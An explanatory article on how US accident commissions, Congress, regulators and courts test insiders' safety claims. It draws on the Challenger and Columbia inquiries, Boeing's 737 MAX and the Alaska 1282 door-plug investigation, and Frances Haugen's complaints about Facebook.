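# How accident commissions, Congress, regulators and courts test insiders' claims about safety

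## What is an insider safety claim, and what does testing one require?

An insider safety claim is a statement by a current or former employee or contractor that an organisation neglected or under-resourced safety, or concealed safety problems. In the United States, accident commissions, congressional committees, regulators and courts test such claims. Their powers and purposes differ, and a claim that one of them settles in months may never come before another. Many of the claims concern safety resourcing, meaning the staff, money and time an organisation gives to safety work. People who have worked at frontier AI developers (companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) now make similar claims, and at these companies safety resourcing also includes computing power.

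### The three cases

The oldest case concerns two shuttles flown by NASA, the American space agency. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor for the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, had advised NASA not to launch. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between booster segments, and the engineers feared that the forecast cold would harden the rings and make them seal too slowly to hold back hot gas. They set a minimum temperature of 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the coldest the O-rings had been on any earlier flight. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected. Thiokol's managers asked for a five-minute break, which lasted about thirty minutes, and then recommended launch. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against the reversal during the break,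 according to testimony in the *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) by the Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate. Allan McDonald, also of Thiokol, was at the launch site and pressed NASA's managers there for a delay.

Seventeen years later, a piece of foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during ascent and hit the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, NASA engineers asked for photographs of the wing. They were worried because cameras at 12 ground sites had produced no clear image of the impact and nobody had ever seen so large a strike so late in ascent, according to a NASA case study of the flight (NASA, 2013). The shuttle broke up on re-entry on 1 February 2003, again with seven people aboard. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three requests for imagery and at least eight "missed opportunities"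 to discover the damage, in a passage that Spaceflight Now reproduced.

The Boeing case began with two crashes of the 737 MAX airliner, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. Ed Pierson, a former senior manager at the 737 factory, told a House committee that he had urged Boeing to stop the production line months before the first crash because tired workers were making mistakes. In 2024 Sam Salehpour, a quality engineer, told senators that Boeing took shortcuts when joining sections of another aircraft, the 787. Boeing denied that factory conditions had caused the crashes and said the 787 was safe. Other current and former employees contacted congressional investigators through a whistleblower link, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020).

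Some insider safety claims involve no crash, such as those Frances Haugen made about Facebook. Haugen, a former product manager there, took internal documents when she left, testified to Congress in October 2021 and filed eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what public companies tell investors. Much of her evidence concerned what Facebook called "integrity" work, its efforts against misinformation, hate speech and other abuse. Just Security, an online law journal, summarised all eight complaints. In one, Haugen alleged that Facebook had not paid for the language skills and cultural knowledge it needed to moderate content around the world, although nearly two-thirds of its 2.8 billion users spoke a language other than English.

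### Four kinds of claim

Insiders tend to combine several claims in one statement. For example, "They cut the inspectors, they ignored me, they told the public all was well, and people died of it" contains four separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Kind of claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A countable fact (headcount, budget, hours) | Payroll, budget or timesheet records, or sworn answers from the officials responsible | Records with a different number, or proof that the count missed people who did the work under another title |
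| A warning given and ignored | A dated document or consistent witnesses, proof of who received the warning, and a record of what they did next | No trace of the warning before the event, a much vaguer text than the insider remembers, or a prompt and serious response |
| A false public statement | The exact words, set beside internal records that contradict them and that the speaker knew about | Records that agree with the statement, or a fair reading on which both are true |
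| A causal claim that lack of resources produced the harm | A chain from the missing staff or money to the failure, and reason to think that more resources would have broken it | Evidence that the failure would have happened with a full staff |

Countable facts are sometimes easy to check, but a count can depend on what it includes. The Rogers Commission found that NASA's chief engineer, who had overall responsibility for safety, reliability and quality assurance, had a staff of 20. One of them spent 25 percent of his time on this work for the shuttle and another spent 10 percent, together about a third of one job. These numbers, which came from interviews with officials, cover only headquarters. Many government and contractor engineers at the Johnson Space Center supported the same programme, so a defender of NASA could truthfully have quoted a far bigger figure.

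An insider and an agency can agree that safety checks were cut but disagree about whether the cut mattered. Eight days after the accident, the Los Angeles Times (1986) quoted a NASA inspector named Huddleston, who said that he was the last of five ranking inspectors who had once shared his oversight role and that the agency now had only about 90 quality control inspectors. A NASA spokesman conceded that the agency had sharply reduced its inspections and explained that it now had a prime contractor.

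The best evidence of a warning is a dated document with an addressee. Boisjoly wrote to Thiokol's vice president of engineering on 31 July 1985 that a failed joint would mean "a catastrophe of the highest order", and he asked for a dedicated team to fix it. His boss stamped the memo "COMPANY PRIVATE", and few people saw it until Boisjoly read it to the Rogers Commission the following February, as he recalls in the Online Ethics Center's *Pre-Disaster Background*. Boisjoly certainly gave the warning, but it is less clear whether Thiokol ignored it, since the company set up an O-ring task force in August 1985. On 1 October Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol manager, opened a report with the word "HELP!" and complained that the task force was constantly being delayed. Some of the papers that the Commission collected also fit poorly with the insiders' account. On 10 December McDonald, who would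 argue against the launch seven weeks later, asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, though he noted that a full solution was some way off.

Spoken warnings are weaker evidence because people on the same call can report hearing different things. Two Marshall managers took part in a call with Thiokol on the evening before the Challenger launch. Judson Lovingood told the Rogers Commission that he had heard a recommendation to delay; Stanley Reinartz had heard some questions that needed looking into. A draft proves what its writer believed that day, but not that anyone else was warned. The Los Angeles Times (2003) reported that Rodney Rocha, a shuttle engineer, drafted an e-mail ten days before Columbia broke up, saying that the damage "could present potentially grave hazards". Proving a warning requires a message that somebody received, such as Rocha's e-mail four days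 into the flight, which asked whether the crew had orders to inspect the wing. Nobody answered it, according to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*.

Whether a company's statement about safety is false can depend on its exact wording. Haugen's complaint about hate speech compared Facebook's claim that it proactively removed over 90 percent of "identified" hate speech with internal records that put actual removal as low as 3 to 5 percent. Both figures can be true. Suppose users post 1,000 hateful messages and Facebook removes 40, including 38 that its software found before any user complained. The company can report a proactive rate of 95 percent even though it removed only 4 percent of the hate speech. Just Security paraphrases Mark Zuckerberg as telling Congress that Facebook removes 94 percent of hate speech. If he said that, the internal records would contradict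 him. Just Security cautioned that the figures are difficult to compare, because executives and internal researchers framed them differently and the underlying documents were not public.

Investigators are most cautious about causes. After the Challenger accident, the Rogers Commission could establish part of the causal chain. O-rings in the joints between booster segments had been damaged once in the first nine flights, then on more than half of the missions from the tenth onward. The safety organisation had done no analysis that would have revealed this trend, and staff cuts had seriously limited it. But the Commission wrote only that a properly functioning programme "might" have avoided the accident.

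The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) found that NASA's safety programmes were grossly inadequate, but also that information about the faulty joint had already reached all levels of shuttle management. The committee blamed years of poor technical decisions by people who had that information and failed to act on it. If the committee was right, a bigger safety staff might only have produced another warning that went unheeded. The Columbia board made a stronger claim about management, whose practices it called "as much a cause" of the accident as the foam. It was more cautious about money, saying in the text that Spaceflight Now published that the accident was likely related "in some degree" to NASA's budgets, among other things.

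### Asking, compelling and lying

Nearly all the evidence in the table belongs to the organisation under suspicion. An investigator can ask for it, and many organisations agree, partly because they expect worse if they refuse. But an organisation that cooperates voluntarily chooses what to hand over and faces no penalty for withholding the rest. A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents, with a penalty for refusing. Document production means handing over internal records to an investigator or an opposing party, whether voluntarily or under compulsion.

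If someone refuses a federal regulator's subpoena, the regulator has to ask a court to enforce it. A person who then defies the court risks being held in contempt and fined or jailed until he complies. If a witness refuses a congressional subpoena, either house can vote to hold him in contempt and refer the case for prosecution. A conviction carries by statute a jail term of one to twelve months, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. Some refusals are lawful. The Fifth Amendment protects a person, though not a corporation, from having to give self-incriminating testimony, and in court a company can usually withhold confidential advice from its lawyers.

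Sworn testimony is evidence given under oath. A witness who deliberately lies under oath about something material commits perjury, for which federal law allows up to five years in prison. A separate statute sets the same maximum for knowing and material falsehoods told to a federal agency or a congressional investigation, even without an oath. For either crime, a prosecutor must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. Honest mistakes are not crimes, so testimony without documents settles less than one might hope. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, told the Rogers Commission that everyone had known of the concern about O-rings and that the flight readiness record would show this. The Commission went through the record, several inches of paper, and found no mention of the concern in the reviews for Challenger's last flight.

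An insider ultimately needs a finding, which is a published conclusion by an official body or court that something stated as fact is true or false. Settlements, unanswered complaints and suspicions, even official ones, are not findings. For example, the Commission's chairman voiced a suspicion on 15 February 1986 when he announced that the decision process "may have been flawed". The Commission made its finding in June, when it concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself at Marshall's urging and "contrary to the views of its engineers".

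### What each body is for

Accident commissions look for causes. The order that created the Rogers Commission told its members to establish the probable cause or causes of the accident and to recommend corrective action. They counted safety staff because the number was relevant to how the warning signs went unnoticed. How far back to trace a cause is partly the investigators' choice. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) criticises many inquiries for stopping at the broken part and the person who made the mistake, and the board deliberately went on to examine NASA's history and budgets. But a commission of this kind is created only after an accident, so an engineer who says that a programme is dangerously short of staff has no commission to go to if the programme has not yet failed. The same limit applies in large part to the National Transportation Safety Board,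 the permanent federal body that investigates air crashes.

Congress investigates to inform legislation and oversee agencies, so its inquiries have wider scope, but it also has a stake in what they find. The House Committee on Science and Technology had authorised the money for the shuttle, and it said that Congress and the Administration had helped create the pressure to fly too often. Beyond the O-rings, it examined issues such as contracts that rewarded cost and schedule more than safety. The committee also doubted that NASA still had enough technical expertise after years of staff reductions, a claim about resources much like those insiders make, but it decided that its record was "not sufficient to warrant a formal finding".

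Regulators enforce rules, so they consider an insider's claim to the extent that it describes a violation. Securities law does not tell a social network how many moderators to hire, so Haugen's complaint about languages reached the SEC as a complaint about honesty. Facebook had told the public that it was "committed to international issues," but she alleged that its spending showed otherwise. As Just Security explains, the company's legal risk depended on whether its statements were false and material to investors, not on whether it was moral to put profit ahead of people. The SEC had to review her submission but could choose whether to investigate and how long to take. The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, likewise asks whether a manufacturer has met its standards.

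Courts resolve disputes between parties. A judge will consider whether a safety department was too small only if someone with a legal right to sue claims it was and the answer affects who wins. Within those limits, the parties can investigate in depth through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents and sworn answers from the other. They can also settle at any point, and then the court may never rule on the insider's claim.

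### Two ways of measuring time

The measured length of an investigation depends on the starting date. Time from event is the number of days between an accident or disclosure and the finding about it. Time from claim is the number of days between an insider's first recorded warning or complaint and that finding. The Rogers Commission reported on 6 June 1986, 129 days after Challenger's launch and 310 days after Boisjoly's memo of July 1985. The Commission also discovered an earlier warning. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, had submitted a report on 21 October 1977 that called leaving the joint design unchanged "unacceptable". The finding came 3,150 days after Ray's report, or more than eight and a half years.

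## What could the Challenger and Columbia commissions compel?

Neither commission could subpoena anyone. The President's 1986 order and the NASA administrator's 2003 charter required NASA to cooperate but placed no duty on the companies that built the shuttle. The Rogers Commission swore in witnesses and questioned the central ones in public, while the Columbia board took unsworn statements and promised to keep them confidential.

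### The Rogers Commission's powers

President Reagan created the Challenger commission on 3 February 1986, six days after the accident. Executive Order 12546 (Reagan Library, 1986) allowed it up to 20 members and gave it 120 days to report to the President and NASA's administrator. The heads of federal departments and agencies had to supply whatever information the commission required, "to the extent permitted by law", but the order did not mention subpoenas or oaths. NASA also had to provide staff, offices and money, so the agency under investigation paid for much of the inquiry.

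White House spokesman Larry Speakes told reporters that Reagan was prepared to grant subpoena power if the Commission needed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Names 12 for Shuttle Probe*. Speakes also promised the members full access to NASA's data and to information from other agencies and suppliers. William Rogers, the chairman and a former secretary of state, expected no difficulty in "getting all the information we want".

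In practice, NASA and Thiokol had reasons to cooperate without a subpoena. NASA's acting administrator, William Graham, answered to the President, who had created the Commission. Graham promised full cooperation, and on 10 February he ordered a technical team to review NASA's testimony word by word and correct anything incomplete or potentially misleading. Thiokol's executives pledged support early on, and they had good reason to, since NASA bought the company's boosters. The Commission also swore in witnesses, although the order that created it did not mention oaths. Even without an oath, anyone who knowingly lied to the Commission probably risked prosecution under the law on false statements to federal agencies.

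### How the engineers' objections came out

The Rogers Commission first learned of the long-running worries about the booster seals from a newspaper. On Sunday 9 February the New York Times published a story based on internal NASA documents, including a July 1985 memo by Richard Cook, a financial analyst who had joined the agency that month. The Commission met in closed session the next day, and the transcript shows that Rogers, the chairman, was polite but annoyed. He said he would have expected NASA to be eager to raise the subject when it briefed the members the previous week. He told the officials that the inquiry was not adversarial, and that he hoped they would volunteer information so the Commission would not have to "ask for everything in advance". Michael Weeks, a senior official in NASA's shuttle office, advised the members to discount Cook's memo "to a fairly great extent" because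 Cook was new and had been picking up information in hallways.

Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at Marshall, then took the oath and briefed the members on the joints. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked whether NASA had any internal correspondence about concerns over the O-rings. Mulloy mentioned some test results. William Lucas, Marshall's director, added that he believed Mulloy and others had talked with Thiokol shortly before the launch.

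Mulloy said that in that discussion, Thiokol had pointed out that the O-rings would be colder than on any earlier flight. He said that after the discussion, "we all concluded that there was no problem" with the predicted temperatures. He left out Thiokol's initial recommendation against launching. Allan McDonald was one of four Thiokol representatives whom NASA had brought to the session. When the question of attendance came up, he confirmed that he had been at the meeting and said nothing more.

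The conversation moved on to ice on the launch pad, leak-test ports and a planned trip to Florida. Seven transcript pages later, Mulloy told Rogers that McDonald wanted to make a point. McDonald said that Thiokol itself had called the meeting and had recommended against launching below 53 degrees. Rogers asked him to stand up and say it again, louder.

McDonald told the members that Thiokol had later changed its position, after NASA called the temperature data inconclusive. The coldest flight had shown the worst leakage of soot past a primary seal, but the next worst had come on a launch at about 75 degrees. He could not say what had persuaded his colleagues in Utah, because he had been in Florida during their private discussion. Rogers warned that this part of his account was hearsay and said that the Commission needed to question the people who had made the decision. But McDonald had the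 charts that Thiokol had faxed to NASA that evening, so the Commission did not have to rely on his memory alone for the original recommendation.

A subpoena would have been little use that afternoon, since the members did not yet know there was a recommendation to ask for. Ride had asked about memos, and Mulloy may have been honest when he replied that he knew of none at Marshall about launching with cold O-rings. The crucial fact came from a contractor's employee who heard an incomplete account and corrected it in front of his company's customer. The members could then easily test his claim, because dozens of people knew about the call.

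Four days later the Commission questioned some of them in a closed session at the Kennedy Space Center. According to the Rogers Commission's record of the session, its executive director, Alton Keel, read McDonald's earlier statements aloud to the people involved. The members heard Mulloy first, then the Thiokol executives Jerry Mason and Robert Lund, then the engineers Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, and finally McDonald.

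The next day, when Rogers voiced his suspicion about the decision process, he also disclosed that the Commission had asked Graham to keep anyone involved in that process off NASA's internal investigation teams. Until then the members had mostly overseen NASA's inquiry. According to Appendix A of the Rogers Commission's report, they now became "active investigators", formed four panels, and sent working groups to Marshall, Kennedy and Thiokol. Keel was gathering a staff of 15 investigators from other agencies and the military.

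The Commission interviewed more than 160 people and held more than 35 panel sessions, which produced almost 12,000 pages of transcript. Its hearings added another 2,800 pages, and it collected almost 6,300 documents totalling more than 122,000 pages. The appendix lists 37 people interviewed about the call on the evening before launch and 21 interviewed about safety, reliability and quality assurance. The organisations under investigation still did much of the technical work, with more than 1,300 NASA employees and over 3,100 people from its contractors taking part.

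### Engineers against managers, in public

The Commission examined the dispute over the launch in public hearings on 25, 26 and 27 February. This time McDonald testified first, before Mason, according to the published contents list of the hearings (Rogers Commission, 1986). Boisjoly and Thompson followed, then Lund and two other Thiokol witnesses. The hearing record also includes McDonald's notes of 27 January, which begin with a call from Robert Ebeling in Utah about the cold forecast for the next morning. Harwood (1986), in *Voyage Into History*, quotes McDonald's recollection of telling NASA's managers that night that if anything went wrong, he would not want to be the one explaining the launch to "a board of inquiry".

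Four Thiokol engineers testified on the first day that NASA's propulsion experts had attacked their data during the call. NASA officials replied that the data "didn't hold together", the Los Angeles Times reported in *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. Lucas said his reporting chain had not required him to pass Thiokol's concerns to the officials in charge of the launch. He said he had relied on a Thiokol vice president's written recommendation to launch and had not known that the company's executives drafted it without their engineers' support.

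A similar dispute emerged over Rockwell, which built the orbiter. Its engineers had feared that ice from the launch pad would damage the heat-resistant tiles. Robert Glaysher, a Rockwell vice president, testified that he had told NASA less than three hours before launch that "Rockwell cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle manager who heard him, testified that he had taken this as a concern, not a request to stop. Jesse Moore, who ran the shuttle programme, said he had learned of the safety concerns at both companies only after the accident.

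Public questioning could not settle what Glaysher had meant to convey, but it put both versions on the record with the names of those who gave them. It also exposed a fault that existed whichever version was right. NASA's final countdown had no step at which each main contractor had to say yes or no to the launch. On the 24th of the Commission's 120 days, Rogers told the shuttle officials that the process was "clearly flawed".

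McDonald and Boisjoly lost responsibilities at Thiokol after they testified. On 2 May they told a closed session that the company had moved them to jobs in which they no longer dealt directly with NASA, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Engineers Who Fought Launch Given New Jobs*. McDonald said that he had not been demoted, but that the company "just took my people away" and gave him more menial work. Commission members asked whether Thiokol was punishing the two men. The Commission could embarrass the company by publishing the testimony, as it did, but the executive order gave it no power to protect witnesses.

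### A board appointed by NASA

Sean O'Keefe, NASA's administrator, activated the Columbia board at 10:30 a.m. on 1 February 2003, about ninety minutes after NASA lost contact with the shuttle. He was following a contingency plan that NASA had adopted after Challenger, which automatically gave most seats to the holders of certain government posts, such as the Air Force's chief of safety and the head of accident investigation at the Federal Aviation Administration. O'Keefe chose the chairman, retired admiral Harold Gehman, and added the director of a NASA research centre. NASA also supplied the board's first executive secretary and its lawyer, according to Appendix A of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report.

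NASA revised the board's charter within a week. The 6 February version, reproduced in SpaceRef's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) Charter* (2003), allowed the board to take testimony and impound property, equipment and records. It ordered all parts of NASA to cooperate fully and provide any records the board requested. It did not include subpoena power, and it ruled out using the investigation to determine legal liability or discipline anyone.

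Members of Congress from both parties thought that NASA still had too much control. At a hearing on 12 February, Sherwood Boehlert, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, asked O'Keefe to state in writing that the board did not need NASA's approval for how it investigated. Representative Bart Gordon, a senior Democrat on the committee, said that the guidelines "won't pass anybody's 'smell test' of independence". Lawmakers also wanted the board to have more than the 60 days then planned. O'Keefe agreed to make changes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Columbia Panel Autonomy Avowed*. The board's report differs slightly, saying that Gehman and his colleagues had themselves proposed a rewrite during their first week. Both accounts may be true, since the board and Congress wanted much the same thing.

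O'Keefe signed the new charter on 18 February. The board would have its own staff, budget and records, and Gehman could appoint further members. NASA would receive the final report at the same time as Congress, the White House, the public and the astronauts' families, and any member who disagreed could publish a minority report. O'Keefe also released the board from NASA's standard procedures for investigating accidents. The board's list of these changes does not include subpoena power.

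Five people from outside government joined the board between 6 February and 5 March, including Ride, who had served on the Rogers Commission. NASA made them full-time federal employees and paid them from congressional appropriations that it administered. This was odd for a board that had just fought for its independence from NASA, but the board was about to examine a major shuttle contract and feared that someone might sue its members over their work. The Federal Tort Claims Act protects federal employees against such suits.

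Being federal employees also made it easier for the board's members to deliberate in private. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires advisory committees to announce their meetings and give the public access to their deliberations, but it exempts committees made up entirely of full-time federal employees. The board had concluded that the Act's formalities did not suit a fast, full-time investigation. Reagan, by contrast, had cited the Act as part of his authority for creating the Rogers Commission.

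Like its predecessor, the board got most of what it wanted by asking. Investigators sent NASA more than 600 requests for information or action, each on a standard form signed by a board member, who could send it back if the answer was unsatisfactory. On 25 February Gehman wrote to O'Keefe asking him to reassign top shuttle managers involved in the flight, much as Rogers had done in 1986. The board's executive summary, reprinted in the House Science Committee's *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003), reports more than 200 formal interviews and more than 30,000 documents. Insiders could also contact the board anonymously by telephone hotline, post or website. The public sent in about 3,000 submissions by these routes, and the board's staff acted on more than 750 of them.

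### Confidential or public testimony?

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board took many of its interviews as privileged witness statements, which accident investigators promise not to publish or use for punishment. Investigators recorded and transcribed each interview, and the witness signed the transcript to confirm its accuracy but did not swear an oath. Only the 13 board members and a few authorised staff could read the statements, which were exempt from requests under the Freedom of Information Act. However, the board had pledged to alert NASA and Congress if it found evidence of a crime or wilful negligence, even in a privileged statement.

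Gehman believed that people who had made mistakes, or who suspected faults in their organisation, would hold back if they feared losing their jobs. In Spaceflight Now's *No 'privileged' testimony or transcripts to be made public* (2003), he said that confidentiality would let his board learn things that the Rogers Commission could never have learned. He also promised that the board would not include an accusation in its report without corroboration. If a witness said that a meeting had been a sham, for instance, the board would look for other evidence and publish that evidence. An employee who was "mad at his boss" could say so in private, but the board would not publish the complaint on his word alone.

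What happened to McDonald and Boisjoly after Challenger somewhat supports Gehman's argument. Yet both men also spoke frankly in public, and McDonald's first disclosure, though made in a closed session, was not anonymous. Confidentiality probably matters more for witnesses who are less determined or who have mistakes of their own to admit. Its obvious drawback was that the public would never hear directly from Linda Ham, who chaired the team that managed Columbia's flight, whereas Mulloy and Lucas had to defend their Challenger decisions in open hearings.

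Congress objected that it could not check the board's work. At a Senate hearing on 14 May, Ernest Hollings, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, asked Gehman whether he had promised anyone confidentiality that would keep their statement from the committee. Gehman said he had, but that the committee could still get access and their staffs were negotiating how, according to SpaceRef's *Transcript (Part 2)* (2003). Gordon also objected that Gehman had told senior members of the House committee he would share the privileged testimony and had then written to say he would not, SpaceNews reported. Gordon argued that nobody could be sure the findings were credible and independent if Congress could not see the material behind them. He pointed out that Congress routinely handled national security secrets, and called it a mistake to have let NASA appoint the board.

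Corroboration only partly answers Gordon, because it keeps false accusations out of the report but does not help an outsider discover whether the board overlooked a true one. Suppose an engineer said he had privately warned his manager, and the manager denied it. Without a document or a third witness, the board would have to leave the claim out, and readers of the report would not know that anyone had made it. In 1986 the two could have disagreed in a public hearing, as Glaysher and Aldrich did.

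The House Science Committee's *Agreement Reached With Gehman Board* (2003) sets out in full the agreement the two sides reached in June. In his letter of 12 June, Gehman described the interviews as "voluntary, unsworn statements" and warned that publishing them would discourage witnesses in future accidents. But he offered the chairman and the senior minority member full access to about 200 unredacted confidential interviews. They could admit other committee members and name up to four professional staff each. If a member asked for a printed copy, a board representative would bring it, stay while the member read it and take it back. All other copies would remain at the board's offices. Readers could take handwritten notes but could not share them with anyone outside the agreement, and nobody could publish a passage that would reveal a witness's identity. The Senate committee reached an identical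 agreement.

Boehlert and Ralph Hall, the committee's senior Democrat, accepted these terms the next day, but wrote that only a successful claim of executive privilege, the President's right to withhold certain information, could lawfully keep such material from Congress. They doubted that a claim would succeed here, and they reserved the right to subpoena witnesses and documents. The board's promise covered only the interviews, so Congress could still call the same people and question them under oath. The agreement largely met Gordon's objection for Congress, but a journalist or a NASA engineer still had to trust that the board had used the interviews fairly.

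### The power Congress added in 2005

Gordon also wanted a different kind of body to investigate the next accident, an independent commission appointed by the President. He introduced a bill to create one on 12 June 2003, the date of Gehman's letter, and SpaceRef's *H. R. 2450* (2003) reproduces the text. A House subcommittee approved the bill in October by a unanimous voice vote, according to Government Executive's *House panel creates commission to probe future space tragedies* (2003). Similar provisions became law on 30 December 2005 and are now a chapter of the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*.

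Section 70705 of that title lets a future commission administer oaths and require witnesses to testify and produce documents "by subpoena or otherwise". The earlier inquiries formally had neither power. The subpoena power also extends to private companies, which the orders of 1986 and 2003 did not cover. Federal agencies must supply information on request, as far as the law allows. The commission must identify the cause and all contributing factors, and it may add any finding it considers important, even one unrelated to the accident. It could therefore make a finding about safety staffing without first proving that a shortage had contributed to the loss.

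The law also changes who may investigate. The President must establish the commission within 7 days and appoint its 15 members within 30 days of the incident. Federal employees and anyone with a current or pending NASA contract cannot serve. These rules would have excluded the serving officers and officials who made up most of the original Columbia board. They would also rule out putting outside members on the federal payroll as full-time employees.

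The subpoena power applies only after an accident or deliberate act causes a loss that the law specifies. The list includes the loss of a space shuttle, and the loss of the International Space Station or its ability to operate. It also includes the loss of any other crewed spacecraft that the federal government owns, or that is carrying a government astronaut or federally funded researcher under an agreement with the government. The death of one crew member or passenger on any of these spacecraft is enough. Congress widened the rule in 2017 to include flights under NASA's Space Act agreements, which are not ordinary contracts. The law does not cover a private company's flight that carries only paying tourists on its own spacecraft, or even a serious near miss if the spacecraft and everyone aboard survive.

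## What can the National Transportation Safety Board compel, and what could it not get from Boeing?

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can subpoena witnesses and documents, which neither shuttle inquiry could do. But after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, the board could not get a record of who had removed the panel at Boeing's factory, because apparently nobody had made one. It never identified the workers. It found that four bolts were missing when the aircraft left Boeing, and it named inadequate training as part of the probable cause.

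### Powers without penalties

Section 1113 of the federal transport code, in govinfo's *Title 49—Transportation*, lets the board hold hearings, administer oaths and subpoena witnesses and evidence from anywhere in the United States. Like a regulator, the board has to go to court to enforce a subpoena. A company can therefore put its objections to a judge before it faces any penalty, but the dispute takes time, during which witnesses forget things. The section also lets the board demand written answers from government bodies and from anyone who transports people or goods, which covers an airline but apparently not a manufacturer such as Boeing.

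The board is permanent, so it can start work within hours of a crash, without waiting for a president to appoint members or an agency to write a charter. But its staff must split their time among many investigations. The board handles about 2,200 domestic and 450 foreign cases a year, and it had 429 employees in March 2024, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Reviews Ongoing NTSB Investigations*.

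The board cannot fine a manufacturer for unsafe work or order it to change anything. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1975 so that it could criticise the department's regulators, including the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Witnesses also have less to fear from investigators who cannot penalise them. But companies and regulators can ignore the board's advice. The board recommended in 1995 and again in 2010 that the FAA require restraints for small children on aircraft. The FAA did not adopt either recommendation, and three infants on the Alaska flight were travelling on adults' laps.

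Under the party system, the board lets the companies involved in an accident supply experts and facts to its investigation. Boeing's engineers know how the company builds a 737 far better than the board's staff could, and the people who can fix a dangerous defect hear about it early if investigators find one. But the system also gives a company a role in investigating its own conduct. In the Alaska case, the board relied on Boeing's engineers to work out how many bolts would have held the panel, and on Boeing to search its own files for the missing record.

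Section 1154 of the same code bars anyone from using any part of the board's accident report as evidence in a suit for damages. This keeps the board out of fights over liability and lets companies help it without making the case against themselves. A passenger who sues Boeing therefore cannot rely on the board's conclusion that training was inadequate and has to prove it again. But the board's regulations treat its investigators' factual reports as separate documents, which courts may admit.

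### Two months of requests

Alaska Airlines flight 1282 was climbing through 14,830 feet, about six minutes after leaving Portland, Oregon, when its left door plug flew off. A door plug is a panel that fills an exit opening the airline does not use. This one was about 29 inches wide and 59 inches high. The two seats nearest the hole were empty. Seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely.

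The board first asked Boeing for the names of relevant employees on 9 January, four days after the accident. On 2 February Boeing supplied the names of people "who may provide insight regarding the work performed". The board asked for another list on 2 March, as it prepared for interviews at the factory. Jennifer Homendy, the board's chair, gave these dates in a letter to the Senate Commerce Committee on 13 March, which ABC 17 News quoted in *Boeing is unable to provide key information in door plug blowout investigation*.

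Homendy had told the committee a week earlier, on 6 March, that her investigators had used e-mails, text messages and photographs to work out which two days in September 2023 the work had probably taken place. Boeing still had not given them a record of the work, the names of the 25 people on the team that handled doors, or its procedures for keeping quality records. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's chair, asked whether the missing documents might not exist. "They may not," Homendy replied, according to the transcript in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell to Boeing*. Cantwell wrote to Boeing's chief executive that day and gave him 48 hours to produce the names and documents or explain why he could not.

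A Boeing spokesman said the same day that the company had given the board names early in the investigation, including those of door specialists it believed would have relevant information. Boeing said it had now provided the full list for the door team "in response to a recent request", according to OPB's *NTSB says Boeing is withholding key details about door plug* (2024). It also said that if nobody had documented the removal, there would be no documentation to share.

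Boeing produced the full list four days after the request of 2 March, which fits its account. But it took 24 days after the first request to supply any names and 57 days to supply all of them, which fits the board's. Which account is more convincing depends largely on whether Boeing should have understood the January request for relevant employees to mean the whole door team.

Homendy wrote in her letter of 13 March that the board still did not know who had opened, reinstalled and closed the plug, and that Boeing was "unable to find the records documenting this work", Good Morning America reported. Boeing could not provide security footage either, because it kept recordings for only 30 days. It told CNN that this was standard practice and said it would continue to support the investigation.

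Even with the full list of names, the NTSB could not establish who had opened the door plug or who had closed it. All 24 door workers and their manager eventually gave statements, and 17 production-line employees, including five of the door workers, were interviewed. None said they knew, according to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025). Questioning them all under oath would have made lying riskier, but it would not have helped if they had forgotten or had never known.

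### A record that nobody made

A subpoena cannot recover information that nobody wrote down; at most, it can produce a sworn statement that the record does not exist. Boeing's rules required workers to create a "removal record" whenever they disturbed a part that inspectors had already accepted, but nobody created one for the plug. The record would have listed the steps for putting the plug back and the signatures needed to confirm them. Without it, no inspector checked the plug after workers closed it, and investigators later had no signatures to follow.

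The inspector's account suggests that the removal record never existed. She signed off the repair near the plug and said that she had checked the paperwork, not the aircraft. A removal record attached to the repair order should have alerted her that someone had opened the plug. Boeing could still in theory have lost or destroyed the record, and the board depended on Boeing to search for it outside the main production system.

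Missing records also distort any attempt to measure how often work goes undocumented. A search of Boeing's production system found 62 occasions since 2018, on 28 aircraft, when workers had opened or removed a door plug, and they had created the required records every time. But the search could only find openings that somebody had documented, so the result does not show that workers always complied.

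Some other evidence was gone by the time anyone wanted it. The security footage from September would have expired in October, more than two months before the accident. The FAA normally destroyed its enforcement records five years after closing a case, but Boeing's trouble with the removal process went back at least a decade. The board recommended that the FAA keep such records longer but could not require the agency to do so.

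### How investigators filled the gap

The plug itself provided the best evidence about the bolts. It landed in a Portland neighbourhood, and investigators had it within days. The plug has to move upward before it can come free, and four bolts are supposed to prevent that. The bolt holes lacked the damage that bolts would have caused if the plug had torn loose from them. Faint outlines left by washers showed that at least two of the bolts had once been in place. Lines of dirt and petroleum jelly near the seal showed that the plug had moved gradually upward over many flights. Michigan Public (2025) reported that investigators never found the bolts and believe someone probably threw them away.

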